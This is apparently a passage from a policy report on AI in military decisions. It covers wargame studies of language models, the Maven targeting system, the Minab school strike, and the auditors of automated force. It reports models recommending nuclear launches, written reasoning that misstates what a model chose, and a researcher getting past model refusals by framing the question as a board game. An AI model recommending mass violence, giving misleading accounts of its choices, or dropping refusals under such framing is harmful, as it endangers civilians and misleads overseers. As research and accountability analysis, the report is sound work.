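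In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a rival that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Touchent ran each model thirty times for every combination of three scenarios and four languages. GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in 93 to 100 per cent of runs. When its side was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese.

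A follow-up test suggested that the language Sonnet reasoned in mattered more than the language of the question. When Touchent added an instruction to reason in English, Sonnet's launch rate in the same winning position rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the prompt was in English but told Sonnet to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested eight models with multiple-choice questions. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and each model answered every version of each scenario five times, for about 380,000 responses in total. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of responses, depending on the model. They chose to use them in under 2 per cent.

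GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes it possible to compare the designs:

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country against another model | Tactical use in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | The same, with a fixed last turn | Tactical use in every game |
| Touchent | Advise a country that cannot suffer retaliation and wants to win | Launch in 93–100% of runs |
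| Jensen and colleagues | Pick one of five options in a written scenario | Under 2% of responses |

The figures are not directly comparable, since a game offers many chances to use a weapon and a multiple-choice question only one. Even so, the range is too wide to call GPT-5.2 simply hawkish or restrained. Touchent deliberately made launching the winning move and left civilians out of the prompt. He also presented the task as a board game, partly because several models refused when he asked them directly about a nuclear strike. His results are therefore a poor guide to what a model would tell a real president, but better evidence of how much the person who writes the prompt can influence the recommendation. In a government, that person might be a junior staff officer whom nobody would normally think of as having taken part in the decision.

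### Asking the same question twice

The most important result for accountability from Jensen and colleagues is that the models answered inconsistently. The researchers ran each escalation prompt five times, shuffling the order of the options between runs, and all five answers matched only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

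Suppose a president asks such a model for advice once, follows it, and later faces an inquiry. Investigators could ask the same model the same question and get a different answer, so they would need a saved copy of the original to prove what the president saw. Officials could ask the question fifty times beforehand and show the president how often the model gave each answer, which would be more honest than presenting a single confident one.

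Language models at least produce reasons in plain words, unlike a system that reports only a percentage. Payne's games generated about 780,000 words of such reasoning. In Touchent's English runs with victory already certain, Sonnet recommended a launch in one of the 13 cases where its reasoning used moral terms, and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Moral terms evidently went with fewer launch recommendations, but Touchent cautions that the model generates the reasoning and the decision together, so the reasoning may not have caused the decision.

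A written reason can also fail to match what happened. On the last turn of one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 chose a series of nuclear strikes that it described in its reasoning as "strictly limited to military targets", but the accident rule turned them into all-out war. Investigators who read only the reasoning would find a plan for a limited attack.

In Erskine's project report, Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes argue that AI could calm crises by helping leaders recognise when a rival is acting out of fear. Payne's transcripts give this some support. In one game, Claude noted in its reasoning that each side might be mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack, and it de-escalated. In another, it described the same kind of spiral but escalated sharply anyway.

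None of the three 2026 studies gave human players the same choices, so they cannot show whether the models are more dangerous than people. When Jensen and colleagues gave models a "none of the above" option, the models used it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, mostly to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them. Forced choices may therefore make the models look cruder than they would be as advisers.

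### Who gets the blame

Surveys on autonomous weapons have mostly measured support. *Algorithmic Aversion?* notes that earlier studies found considerable opposition to "killer robots". Its own survey experiment, with a large sample of Americans, suggests that this opposition depends heavily on whether people think the machines make more mistakes than human-operated weapons. Ondřej Rosendorf and three co-authors ran a similar test in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, support was higher in China, but people in all four countries responded in much the same way to information about the risk of hitting the wrong target.

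A public that judges weapons by their error rates could be a useful check if it learns the true rates. But the Pentagon runs the tests and has an obvious interest in good results.

People can support a weapon and still want somebody to answer for its mistakes. Three survey experiments on a representative American sample varied how much a drone did by itself before a strike killed civilians by mistake. The more autonomous the drone, the less people blamed its human operator. That seems fair to the operator, who had less control. But democratic accountability depends on whether the blame moved up to the commander and the president or disappeared, which this result doesn't show.

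Some experiments let people blame the machine itself. In *AI in the Sky*, Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2017) asked participants to judge a decision-maker who had to either launch a missile at a terrorist compound, endangering a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was an AI, an autonomous drone or a human pilot. Neither committees nor voters can hold a drone to account, so accountability is lost if people blame a machine when they would otherwise have blamed an official. The responsibility gap that philosophers describe would then exist in public opinion too, even where someone is still legally responsible.

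Foreign governments also assign blame. In Erskine's report, Ashley Deeks suggests that adversaries may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's, and advises states to hesitate before deploying systems that are no more accurate than people. This is her judgement, not an experimental finding. If she is right, blaming the software in the air-base scenario would be a less effective apology than blaming an officer who panicked.

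Experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), which Payne cites, found that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because the systems reduce human control. A government could then want its enemies to believe that nobody can stop the system, while telling its own voters that a person is always in charge.

In survey experiments on blame, researchers tell participants truthfully who or what made the decision. A government may hide this from voters, as President Johnson did in 1964 when he concealed his commanders' advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

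## AI-assisted targeting from Project Maven to the Iran war, 2017 to 2026

Voters still do not know what part software played in the American strike that killed more than 150 people at a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. American officers chose targets that day with the help of the Maven Smart System, which recommends targets and weapons for people to approve.

### From a sensor to a strike

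The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, withdrew the next year after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The military used the software in the 2019 raid that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited by Just Security. The software reportedly had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, and CSIS put the number at roughly 80,000 a year later.

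A strike passes through about six steps. The table combines the guide's description of the software with how analysts, lawyers and commanders usually divide the work.

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Decide what to watch, and keep the records of known sites up to date |
| Detection | Draws a yellow box round a possible target in a video or satellite image | Confirm or reject the label |
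| Nomination | Recommends sites for attack | Decide which sites go on the target list |
| Legal review | Nothing, in the public demonstrations | Military lawyers advise whether the target is lawful and whether civilian deaths would be excessive |
| Approval | Ranks the available aircraft and missiles by time, distance and fuel | A commander approves, and an operator orders the strike from the same screen |
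| Damage assessment | Shows footage of the site afterwards | Judge what the strike hit and whom it killed |

People make a judgement at every step, but some judgements are much better checks than others. An analyst confirming a detection can look at the part of the image that the software marked. An officer confirming a nomination often relies on a record of what the building is, and may not know when anyone last checked it. The lawyer relies on the same record. If it lists the building as a barracks, the lawyer will advise that the target is lawful, and that advice will be correct on the facts supplied even if the record is out of date.

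Maven's supporters argue that it leaves people more time for these judgements. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said in March 2026 that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled that people used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. Those transfers were slow, but each one gave somebody a chance to notice a mistake. Commanders can also use the time saved to strike more targets.

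In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The exercises support the claim about speed, but they compared how efficiently the two cells worked, which doesn't show whether 20 people would catch as many wrong targets as 2,000.

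The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from early testing, when it identified tanks correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and its rate fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Just Security. Air Force Times traces the figures to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, but presents them as current. By all accounts Maven has improved greatly since, though CSIS gives no newer rate. A current figure would be useful to Congress, but it would measure only how well the software recognises objects in images, and the error at Minab seems to have been of a different kind.

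### Lavender

Maven mostly identifies places and vehicles, whereas Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza, produced lists of people. *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, an opinion essay in Responsible Statecraft, summarises reporting by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that officers were allowed to kill up to twenty civilians for each junior Hamas member the system flagged, and that they approved targets within seconds.

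The army disputed this account when +972 published it in April 2024. It denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It said analysts had to examine each target independently and officers had to assess the expected civilian harm for each strike. The two versions conflict mainly over what officers did in practice. A log of how long each approval took and which files the officer opened could settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published one.

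The essay argues that an officer who approves such a target is "ratifying a recommendation whose premises they cannot inspect". That is too broad for a tank marked with a yellow box, because anyone can look at the tank, but it is a fairer description of a person on a list. A photograph doesn't show that a man belongs to Hamas, so checking the recommendation means going back through the intelligence, which nobody can do in seconds.

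If the reporting is right, somebody in the army, not the software, set the figure of twenty civilians. That person accepted in advance a large number of deaths, which the officers on duty would then approve one strike at a time. Like Eisenhower's instructions to his nuclear commanders, the figure was a rule written beforehand for events its author would not see. An inquiry could ask that person to justify it without understanding how Lavender worked.

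### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before Maven, according to CSIS. After a month the total was 13,000, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials told reporters Maven had identified the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

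The one sworn figure became public through a lawsuit over air pollution. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, had sued over unpermitted gas turbines in Mississippi that power the data centres of Elon Musk's company xAI. On 15 June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and attached a statement by Stanley, made under oath according to Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*. He said that Grok, xAI's chatbot, had helped American forces send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" during the first four days (C4ISRNET, 2026). He did not explain what operators had used Grok for.

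It is also hard to tell which language model did what. A few months earlier, CSIS had written that Anthropic's Claude powered Maven's language features and that it was unclear which rival models, if any, would join it. By then the Pentagon was trying to remove Claude in its contract dispute with Anthropic. According to Stanley's statement, Grok was in Maven from the start of the war. Both models may have been running at once, so an investigator trying to reconstruct a recommendation would first have to find out which of them had contributed to it.

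Two thousand targets in 96 hours is an average of one every 2.9 minutes. That rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully anyone looked, because many teams can work at the same time. With 20 teams, each would have had about 58 minutes per target. The next table gives the time per target for other numbers of teams, assuming that every team works day and night on one target at a time.

| Teams working in parallel | 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 2,000 targets in 96 hours |
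|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes each | 2.9 minutes each |
| 4 | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 58 minutes |
| 400 | 9.6 hours | 19 hours |

Four teams of five people would match the size of the cell in the Army's exercises, and four hundred such teams would match the staff of 2003. It is not publicly known where between those two the real number lay, how the reviewers divided the work, or how many lawyers they had. The possible review time per target therefore ranges from a glance to more than a full working day, and the target count alone cannot show whether the review was careful or careless.

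Planners probably compiled many of the opening targets weeks or months before the war, which would have given reviewers far longer than the table suggests. But the last check, on whether a site still matches its description on the list, cannot be done months ahead. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators' windows for reviewing the intelligence on each target are "exceedingly small", and that mistakes will follow.

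### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. When the bombing started that morning, the staff closed the school and began calling parents, many of whom had half an hour or less to get there. The first missile hit at about 11.20, and a second hit soon after. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13.

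The American military has admitted very little on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the military's Middle East headquarters, said in May that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base. All other information comes from officials speaking anonymously or from outside investigators.

The accounts agree that the military's information was out of date. Officers at Central Command created the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to preliminary findings that Futurism relays from the *New York Times*. The accounts differ on what the officers thought they were hitting. One source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building was listed as a factory and approved as a target, while another mentioned an arms depot nearby. Egypt Independent reported that the military believed the site was a Guard Corps naval base. There seems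 to have been at least one warning. The Decoder reported that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school, and Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence.

Whether artificial intelligence played a part in the Minab school strike depends on how broadly its role is defined. In March officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to a common human mistake. They said Claude did not directly create targets, though it was used with Maven to find points of interest. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises an October Bloomberg report that cited people involved in the internal review. According to that report, military records still labelled the school as a Guard Corps facility, and Maven then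 included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. The report also said that some Central Command staff put too much confidence in the recommendations, and that specialists in civilian harm, whose offices the Pentagon had cut, did not assess the site.

These accounts are compatible. If Bloomberg's sources are right, people failed to update a record, the software based a recommendation on it, and other people accepted that recommendation. In that case, the software passed on an error already in the files rather than misidentifying the school itself, as it might mistake a lorry for a tank. Its users may have trusted the recommendation more than they would have trusted the old file. That would make Minab a case of automation bias, but nobody has published evidence on whether it happened.

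The officers who dismissed a false warning of a nuclear attack in June 1980 could check the computer's message against sensor feeds that reached them separately. Maven can show several sources side by side, so its users could in principle have made a similar comparison. It is not known whether anyone looked at a recent image of the building before the missiles were launched.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the legal scholar Crootof (2026) compares the Minab strike with earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike on a medical facility killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that software that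 copies the existing process can make the same error faster, and that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent it.

Some of those features would be simple. Targeting experts quoted by The Decoder suggested automatically comparing target lists with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person. Software could run that comparison on 2,000 sites in minutes, which reviewers with 12 minutes per target probably could not do. Minab is therefore evidence against careless use of AI in targeting, but it also supports using AI to check target lists against public data.

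### Who has answered for it

On 7 March President Trump said, without offering evidence, that the attack was "done by Iran", while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, standing next to him, said the matter was under investigation. The next day the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of a Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, according to ProPublica. Iran is not known to have Tomahawks. Within days, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026), a preliminary assessment pointed to an American missile and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation. On 9 March the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a permanent budgeted programme and called for AI-enabled decision-making to be the cornerstone of the military's command strategy.

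The investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told Egypt Independent that publication then waited on further inquiry, because the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That is a plausible reason for delay, but the inquiry was also moving slowly for other reasons. CNN found that the military had put off a review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, Associated Press (2026) quoted an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school.

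Members of Congress publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Representative Jason Crow wrote to Hegseth on 13 October asking for a release date by the 26th. On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the findings back until after the midterm elections of 3 November. Voters went to the polls without them, and on 26 November O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released anything. In 1980, by contrast, Senators Hart and Goldwater published an unclassified report on the June missile warnings about four months after they happened, though nobody had died and no president was implicated.

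The fullest outside judgement so far comes from a fact-finding mission that the UN Human Rights Council set up to examine abuses in Iran. In September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes its view that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" and that the United States had acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness". The article also describes the attack as intentional. The mission found that American forces aimed at that building on purpose and were reckless about what it was, but it did not find that they knew it was full of children. The mission's report also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

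The newsletter writer Shalev reports in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) that the U.N. fact-finding mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. The mission can publish conclusions, but it can't summon an American officer. In Bovens's terms, it is a forum that can pass judgement on an actor that declines to explain itself.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting and a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, since nobody has reported that the software launched anything. But an oversight committee also needs to know which human made the decision, what that person saw on the screen, and how long he or she spent looking at it. The Pentagon may well know all three. No one has publicly accepted responsibility for the strike, and no punishment is publicly known.

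### The decision to go to war

The decision to attack Iran presents none of these puzzles. President Trump gave the order and publicly acknowledged doing so. No published account suggests that software recommended the war or estimated its chances of success for him, although either could have happened in private.

His administration defended the war's legality with several arguments, some of which are hard to reconcile. Zengerle reported that, besides making the usual claim that a president may use force without Congress for important national interests, it insisted that the War Powers Resolution is unconstitutional and so not binding. In 2011, by contrast, Harold Koh had assured senators that the executive branch accepted the resolution's 60-day limit. The administration also argued that it had obeyed the limit. The war began on 28 February, so a report to Congress was due by 2 March and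 the 60 days ran out on 1 May. The White House held that hostilities had ended with the ceasefire of 7 April, when 36 of the 60 days had passed.

But the Resolution has no provision for stopping the count at a ceasefire and restarting it later. If the later strikes counted as a new war, a president could bomb a country for 59 days, pause, and start again as often as he liked, without a vote.

In early June the House voted 215 to 208 for a concurrent resolution directing the president to remove American forces from the hostilities with Iran. The Senate passed it 50 to 48 on 23 June, with four Republicans joining all but one of the Democrats. It was the first concurrent resolution of this kind to pass both houses. The 2019 measure on Yemen was a joint resolution, which is subject to veto, and Trump vetoed it. Trump called the Senate vote "poorly timed and meaningless" and accused its supporters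 of giving "comfort" to Iran.

A White House official said that the resolution had passed only because two Republican senators were absent. He was right if both would have voted no, since a resolution fails on a tie. His more important objection was that the resolution had no legal force because it never went to the president, and most lawyers have agreed with that view since *Chadha*. The president would certainly have vetoed a joint resolution. To override the veto with the same members voting, opponents of the war would have needed 282 votes in the House and 66 in the Senate, 67 and 16 more than they had.

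Axios reported that by July Admiral Cooper was telling Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that tried to pass the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of their strikes for progress towards winning. The targeting systems do not help leaders judge that progress.

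Voters did punish the president's party. On the day of the Senate vote, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that only one American in four thought the war had been worth it. In November the Republicans lost the midterm elections, and both Trump and Vice President JD Vance acknowledged that the war had probably contributed. But the people who lost their seats were legislators, and Trump, who had ordered the war, was not on the ballot. Congress also still controls war funding, which it used to end the bombing of Cambodia in 1973. The administration had been expected to ask for tens of billions of dollars for Iran.

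Automation cannot explain why the war continued despite majority opposition in both houses, because it was known who had decided to go to war, and the war was publicly announced on its first day. Several of the bills before Congress would guarantee that a human stays responsible for the use of force, which would help an investigator at Minab. They would not have given Congress more power over the war, because a human was responsible for it from the start. If defensive software had begun the fighting, as in the air-base scenario, Congress would have needed the same votes to override a veto and would also have had to find out what had happened.

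AI may have affected Congress's position less directly, by speeding up the bombing. The War Powers Resolution sets a sixty-day limit, and Maven increases how much a military can do in a day. If the old ceiling was about 100 targets a day, as CSIS's rough tenfold comparison implies, the 13,000 targets of the first month would have taken 130 days. At that rate, the sixty days would have run out with fewer than half of those targets struck, and the president would have had to ask Congress for permission to hit the rest, or defy it while the main campaign was still under way.

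## Who can audit an automated decision to use force

The Pentagon probably has records that show who approved the strike on the Minab school and what that person saw. To use them, an investigator needs a legal right to see them, enough technical skill to understand them, independence from the people involved, and the power to compel officials to cooperate. Several American institutions meet some of these requirements, but none meets all four.

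| Auditor | What it can see | Whom it answers to | How it can force the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed services and intelligence committees | Reports and briefings that the law requires, and whatever else they can extract | Voters and party leaders | Subpoenas, delayed nominations, cuts in funding |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Most agency records, with weaker rights over intelligence | Congress | Lawsuits for records, but it can only recommend changes |
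| Pentagon inspector general | Department records, unless the defence secretary blocks an inquiry on security grounds | The defence secretary and Congress | Subpoenas, but it can only recommend changes |
| Operational test office | Test data on the weapons it oversees | The defence secretary and Congress | Major weapons cannot enter full production until it reports |
| Civilian-harm offices | Files that commanders share with them | The defence secretary | None |
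| Courts | Evidence in cases they agree to hear, subject to secrecy claims | Nobody, since federal judges serve for life | Binding orders |

### The committees of Congress

In a July 2025 interview with Lawfare, a national security website, Ashley Deeks called Congress the most powerful traditional check on secret executive action. Congress can cut off money, hold hearings and delay a president's nominees. She cited the Church Committee of the 1970s as an example of Congress at full strength. The closest precedent for auditing an automated system is Hart and Goldwater's report on the false missile warnings of June 1980.

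The committees are short of technical staff and have a growing amount to read. Congress required about 500 reports from the Pentagon in 2000 and about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures quoted by Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said he could load the papers for an annual report into an AI system and get a draft with five hours of staff time instead of 200. A committee still needs as long as before to check the report. If the subject is an AI weapon, the committee's staff should ask for the source papers as well as the summary.

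Democrats, the minority party in Congress, have spent much of 2026 requesting information by letter. Representative Crow asked for the Minab findings, and in August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 26 questions about weapons testing. When Democrats take control of both houses in January, they will be able to issue subpoenas. The administration could still fight a subpoena in court, perhaps for longer than the two-year term of a Congress.

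### The Government Accountability Office

GAO, the audit office of Congress, can sue an agency that withholds records, though the president can exempt some foreign intelligence records from such suits. It also has more technical expertise than the committees. Gene Dodaro, then its head, said in 2025 that the office had tripled its science and technology capacity since 2019, according to MeriTalk, a technology news site.

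The most relevant audit is GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, which examined whether the Pentagon follows its own principles for responsible AI. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI by February and thought the true number was higher. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one use each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four said none of the requirements for their system matched the principles, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The division responsible for the principles had filled three of its ten posts, as Oliverio also reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

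The Pentagon had also changed what it meant by responsible AI. A January 2026 strategy told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military applications. Five months earlier, the Pentagon had moved its AI office down a level, so that the office's head reported to Michael rather than to the deputy secretary. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November and that experts asked it to resume releasing the information it used to give the public.

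GAO cannot make the Pentagon act on its findings. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reported that the Pentagon could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce. In October 2026, GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations. Warren and Norcross wrote in an August letter (Senator Warren's office, 2026) that the Pentagon had acted on none of the 13 recommendations in a December 2025 report on weapons testing.

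GAO's independence is also uncertain. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. According to GAO, a commission of congressional leaders recommends at least three candidates, the president nominates one, and the Senate votes. The last one, Dodaro, retired in December 2025, and his deputy, Orice Brown, has been acting head since then (GAO, *Orice W. Brown Biography*, 2026). President Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a White House budget official. A Senate aide said the choice had bypassed the bipartisan process (Heckman, *Trump's GAO pick was a done deal before Congress got a say*, 2026).

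A Senate committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7 along party lines, according to the commentator Litman (2026). Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, is keeping the nomination out of a vote on many nominees at once, according to *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026). As of early December, the full Senate had not voted on the nomination. Ueland may be a fair auditor, but he would start by auditing an administration he had just worked for. He could serve until 2041, and Congress could remove him only by impeachment or by a joint resolution, which a president can veto.

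GAO is also shrinking. It says its 2027 budget request would support 3,210 posts, about a tenth fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. In April a House subcommittee approved a bill with a much larger cut, which would eliminate about 1,000 jobs, according to the campaign group POGO. The bill would also limit GAO's power to sue agencies for records.

### The inspector general

The Pentagon's inspector general investigates the department from inside. In November 2024, as part of a series of reviews of military AI, the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024) found that the AI office had overdue work.

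Inspectors general examine individual strikes. After the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, the Air Force inspector general attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication. He found no violation of the law of war and left any discipline to commanders, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

Two months after Robert Storch published the 2024 review, President Trump dismissed him and more than a dozen other inspectors general. Trump did not give Congress the 30 days' notice and reasons that the law required. A federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors. Storch's successors now know that a president can end an inquiry by dismissing the person in charge and may face no consequence.

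### The operational test office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals such as M16 rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. The office checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions. For years its public reports covered Aegis, the combat system on the *Vincennes*. Few institutions are better placed to test automated weapons before they can kill anyone by mistake.

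Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office in May 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 civilian posts before the order, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Warren and Norcross cite a higher starting figure of 126. The unit that assesses cyber threats fell from ten posts to five, then recovered to nine. Meanwhile, the office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173.

The office's staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes they lacked the expertise to judge. They also had fewer secure rooms for classified work, and for about two months they could not access contractor-managed test data. Some worried that the armed services might use a fast-track purchasing route to avoid realistic testing. In February the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route. New software often suits such a route, so an automated weapon could reach the troops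 without the office having tested it.

By 31 July the office had also removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, while critics expect costly mistakes (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The 2025 order estimated savings of more than $300 million a year, but by May 2026 the department had given Congress no analysis to support the reorganisation.

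### Civilian-harm specialists

The Pentagon set up offices to study why its strikes kill civilians and how to prevent those deaths. Their staff cannot compel anyone to cooperate, and they work for the department they examine, but they understand targeting better than most other auditors. They are also the most likely to ask when someone last confirmed that a building listed as a barracks was still in use as one.

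Just Security reports that resources have fallen drastically since early 2025, although the policies remain in force on paper. Senator Kelly's bill would make the headquarters office permanent by law. None of the Senate bills would systematically require assessing the civilian harm an AI system might cause or reviewing strikes afterward when AI contributed to them.

### The courts

Judges are the most independent of the auditors, but they rarely agree to examine a use of force. They dismissed the cases over launch on warning and Iran Air Flight 655 without deciding whether anyone had done wrong. Deeks told Lawfare that she had little hope for the courts, with a few small exceptions. A judge who asks why a benefits agency's algorithm made a recommendation, and rejects "I don't know" as an answer, may push engineers to build systems whose recommendations can be explained. The Foreign Intelligence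 Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, may receive warrant applications that rely on AI. Public rulings on tools such as facial recognition may also lead secret agencies to reconsider their own use of such tools.

Lawsuits can also bring out facts on subjects the judge never rules on, as the case over xAI's gas turbines did.

### Auditors for companies

The auditors promised in the White House accord of September 2026 will examine companies' internal controls. Reuters reported on 3 December that six firms, including Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The audits could help show whether a supplier had altered a model, but they would not show what an officer did with the model's advice.

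### Approval and review in other democracies

The German government needs approval from the Bundestag, the country's parliament, to deploy forces abroad. A 2005 law requires its request to state the mission's purpose, area, duration and maximum number of soldiers. The Bundestag can accept or refuse the request but not amend it, and it can later recall the troops. In an emergency, the government may deploy forces first and seek approval afterwards.

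Groups in the Bundestag can also sue the government. In 2003 German crews flew in NATO radar aircraft over Turkey, on the edge of the Iraq war, without a Bundestag vote. The Free Democrats sued, and the constitutional court ruled in 2008 that the Bundestag should have approved the mission. The crews had fired nothing, so the ruling means that supplying information can count in Germany as taking part in an armed operation. The American test of "hostilities" is much narrower.

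On the Bundestag's defence committee, a quarter of the members can force an inquiry with power to summon witnesses. The committee used its inquiry powers after a German colonel called in a 2009 air strike near Kunduz, Afghanistan, that killed about a hundred people. A similar rule in Congress would have let Democrats open an inquiry into Minab without waiting for an election.

By convention, the British House of Commons debates military action before it begins, but no court enforces this. The convention had its greatest effect in August 2013, when the Commons voted 285 to 272 against joining strikes on Syria and the government stayed out.

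The Netherlands and Britain also have reviewers who inspect the software of intelligence agencies. In 2022 the Dutch review committee for the intelligence services reported on tools that automatically search public and leaked data, and found that the legal safeguards had fallen behind. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge with his own inspectors and technical advisers, found in 2019 that the security service MI5 had unlawfully handled intercepted data in one of its computer systems. Neither inquiry dealt with weapons, but both show that outsiders with security clearance can examine secret software and publish what they find. The commissioner also has leverage over MI5, which needs his office's approval for new warrants.

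### What the record must contain

Even a well-staffed auditor with full access can only examine what somebody recorded, and the bills of 2026 mostly leave open what that should be. The problems at Minab and in the air-base scenario suggest a minimum:

| Record | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| System version, with its settings and thresholds | Which model contributed, and whether a saved copy gives the same answer |
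| Inputs, with the date of each | Whether anyone had updated the entry for the building |
| Output and confidence, with the options ranked lower | Whether the system expressed doubt that nobody acted on |
| What the person saw, and for how long | Whether a warning or a recent image was on the screen |
| Changes made, including rejected recommendations | Whether people ever overruled the system, and who altered a target |
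| Authority relied on | Which order, finding or rule covered the act, and who signed it |
| Outcome | What the strike hit, whom it killed, and when officials found out |

The authority entry should include the rule as programmers coded it, because the same written rule can be coded in very different ways. Deeks described an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers in three groups to turn a speed limit into software that would issue tickets. One group was told to follow the letter of the law, another its intent, and the third a set of detailed specifications. The groups' programs issued widely different numbers of tickets to the same drivers and differed, for example, on whether a few seconds of speeding counted. The term "major attack" leaves programmers far more room for interpretation than a speed limit does.

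Screen-time logs and a system's explanations in words of its own output can both mislead an auditor. Screen time shows only how long a file was open, not whether anyone read it. An explanation may sound right and still be invented, as Deeks pointed out. Auditors can test an explanation by changing the input it cites and running the saved system again to see whether the output changes.

The people under review should not control the only copy of the audit trail. The officers who hid the bombing of Cambodia also wrote the reports on it. An auditor should therefore compare the trail with evidence the unit did not produce, such as satellite images of the strike site.

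### How many decisions to check

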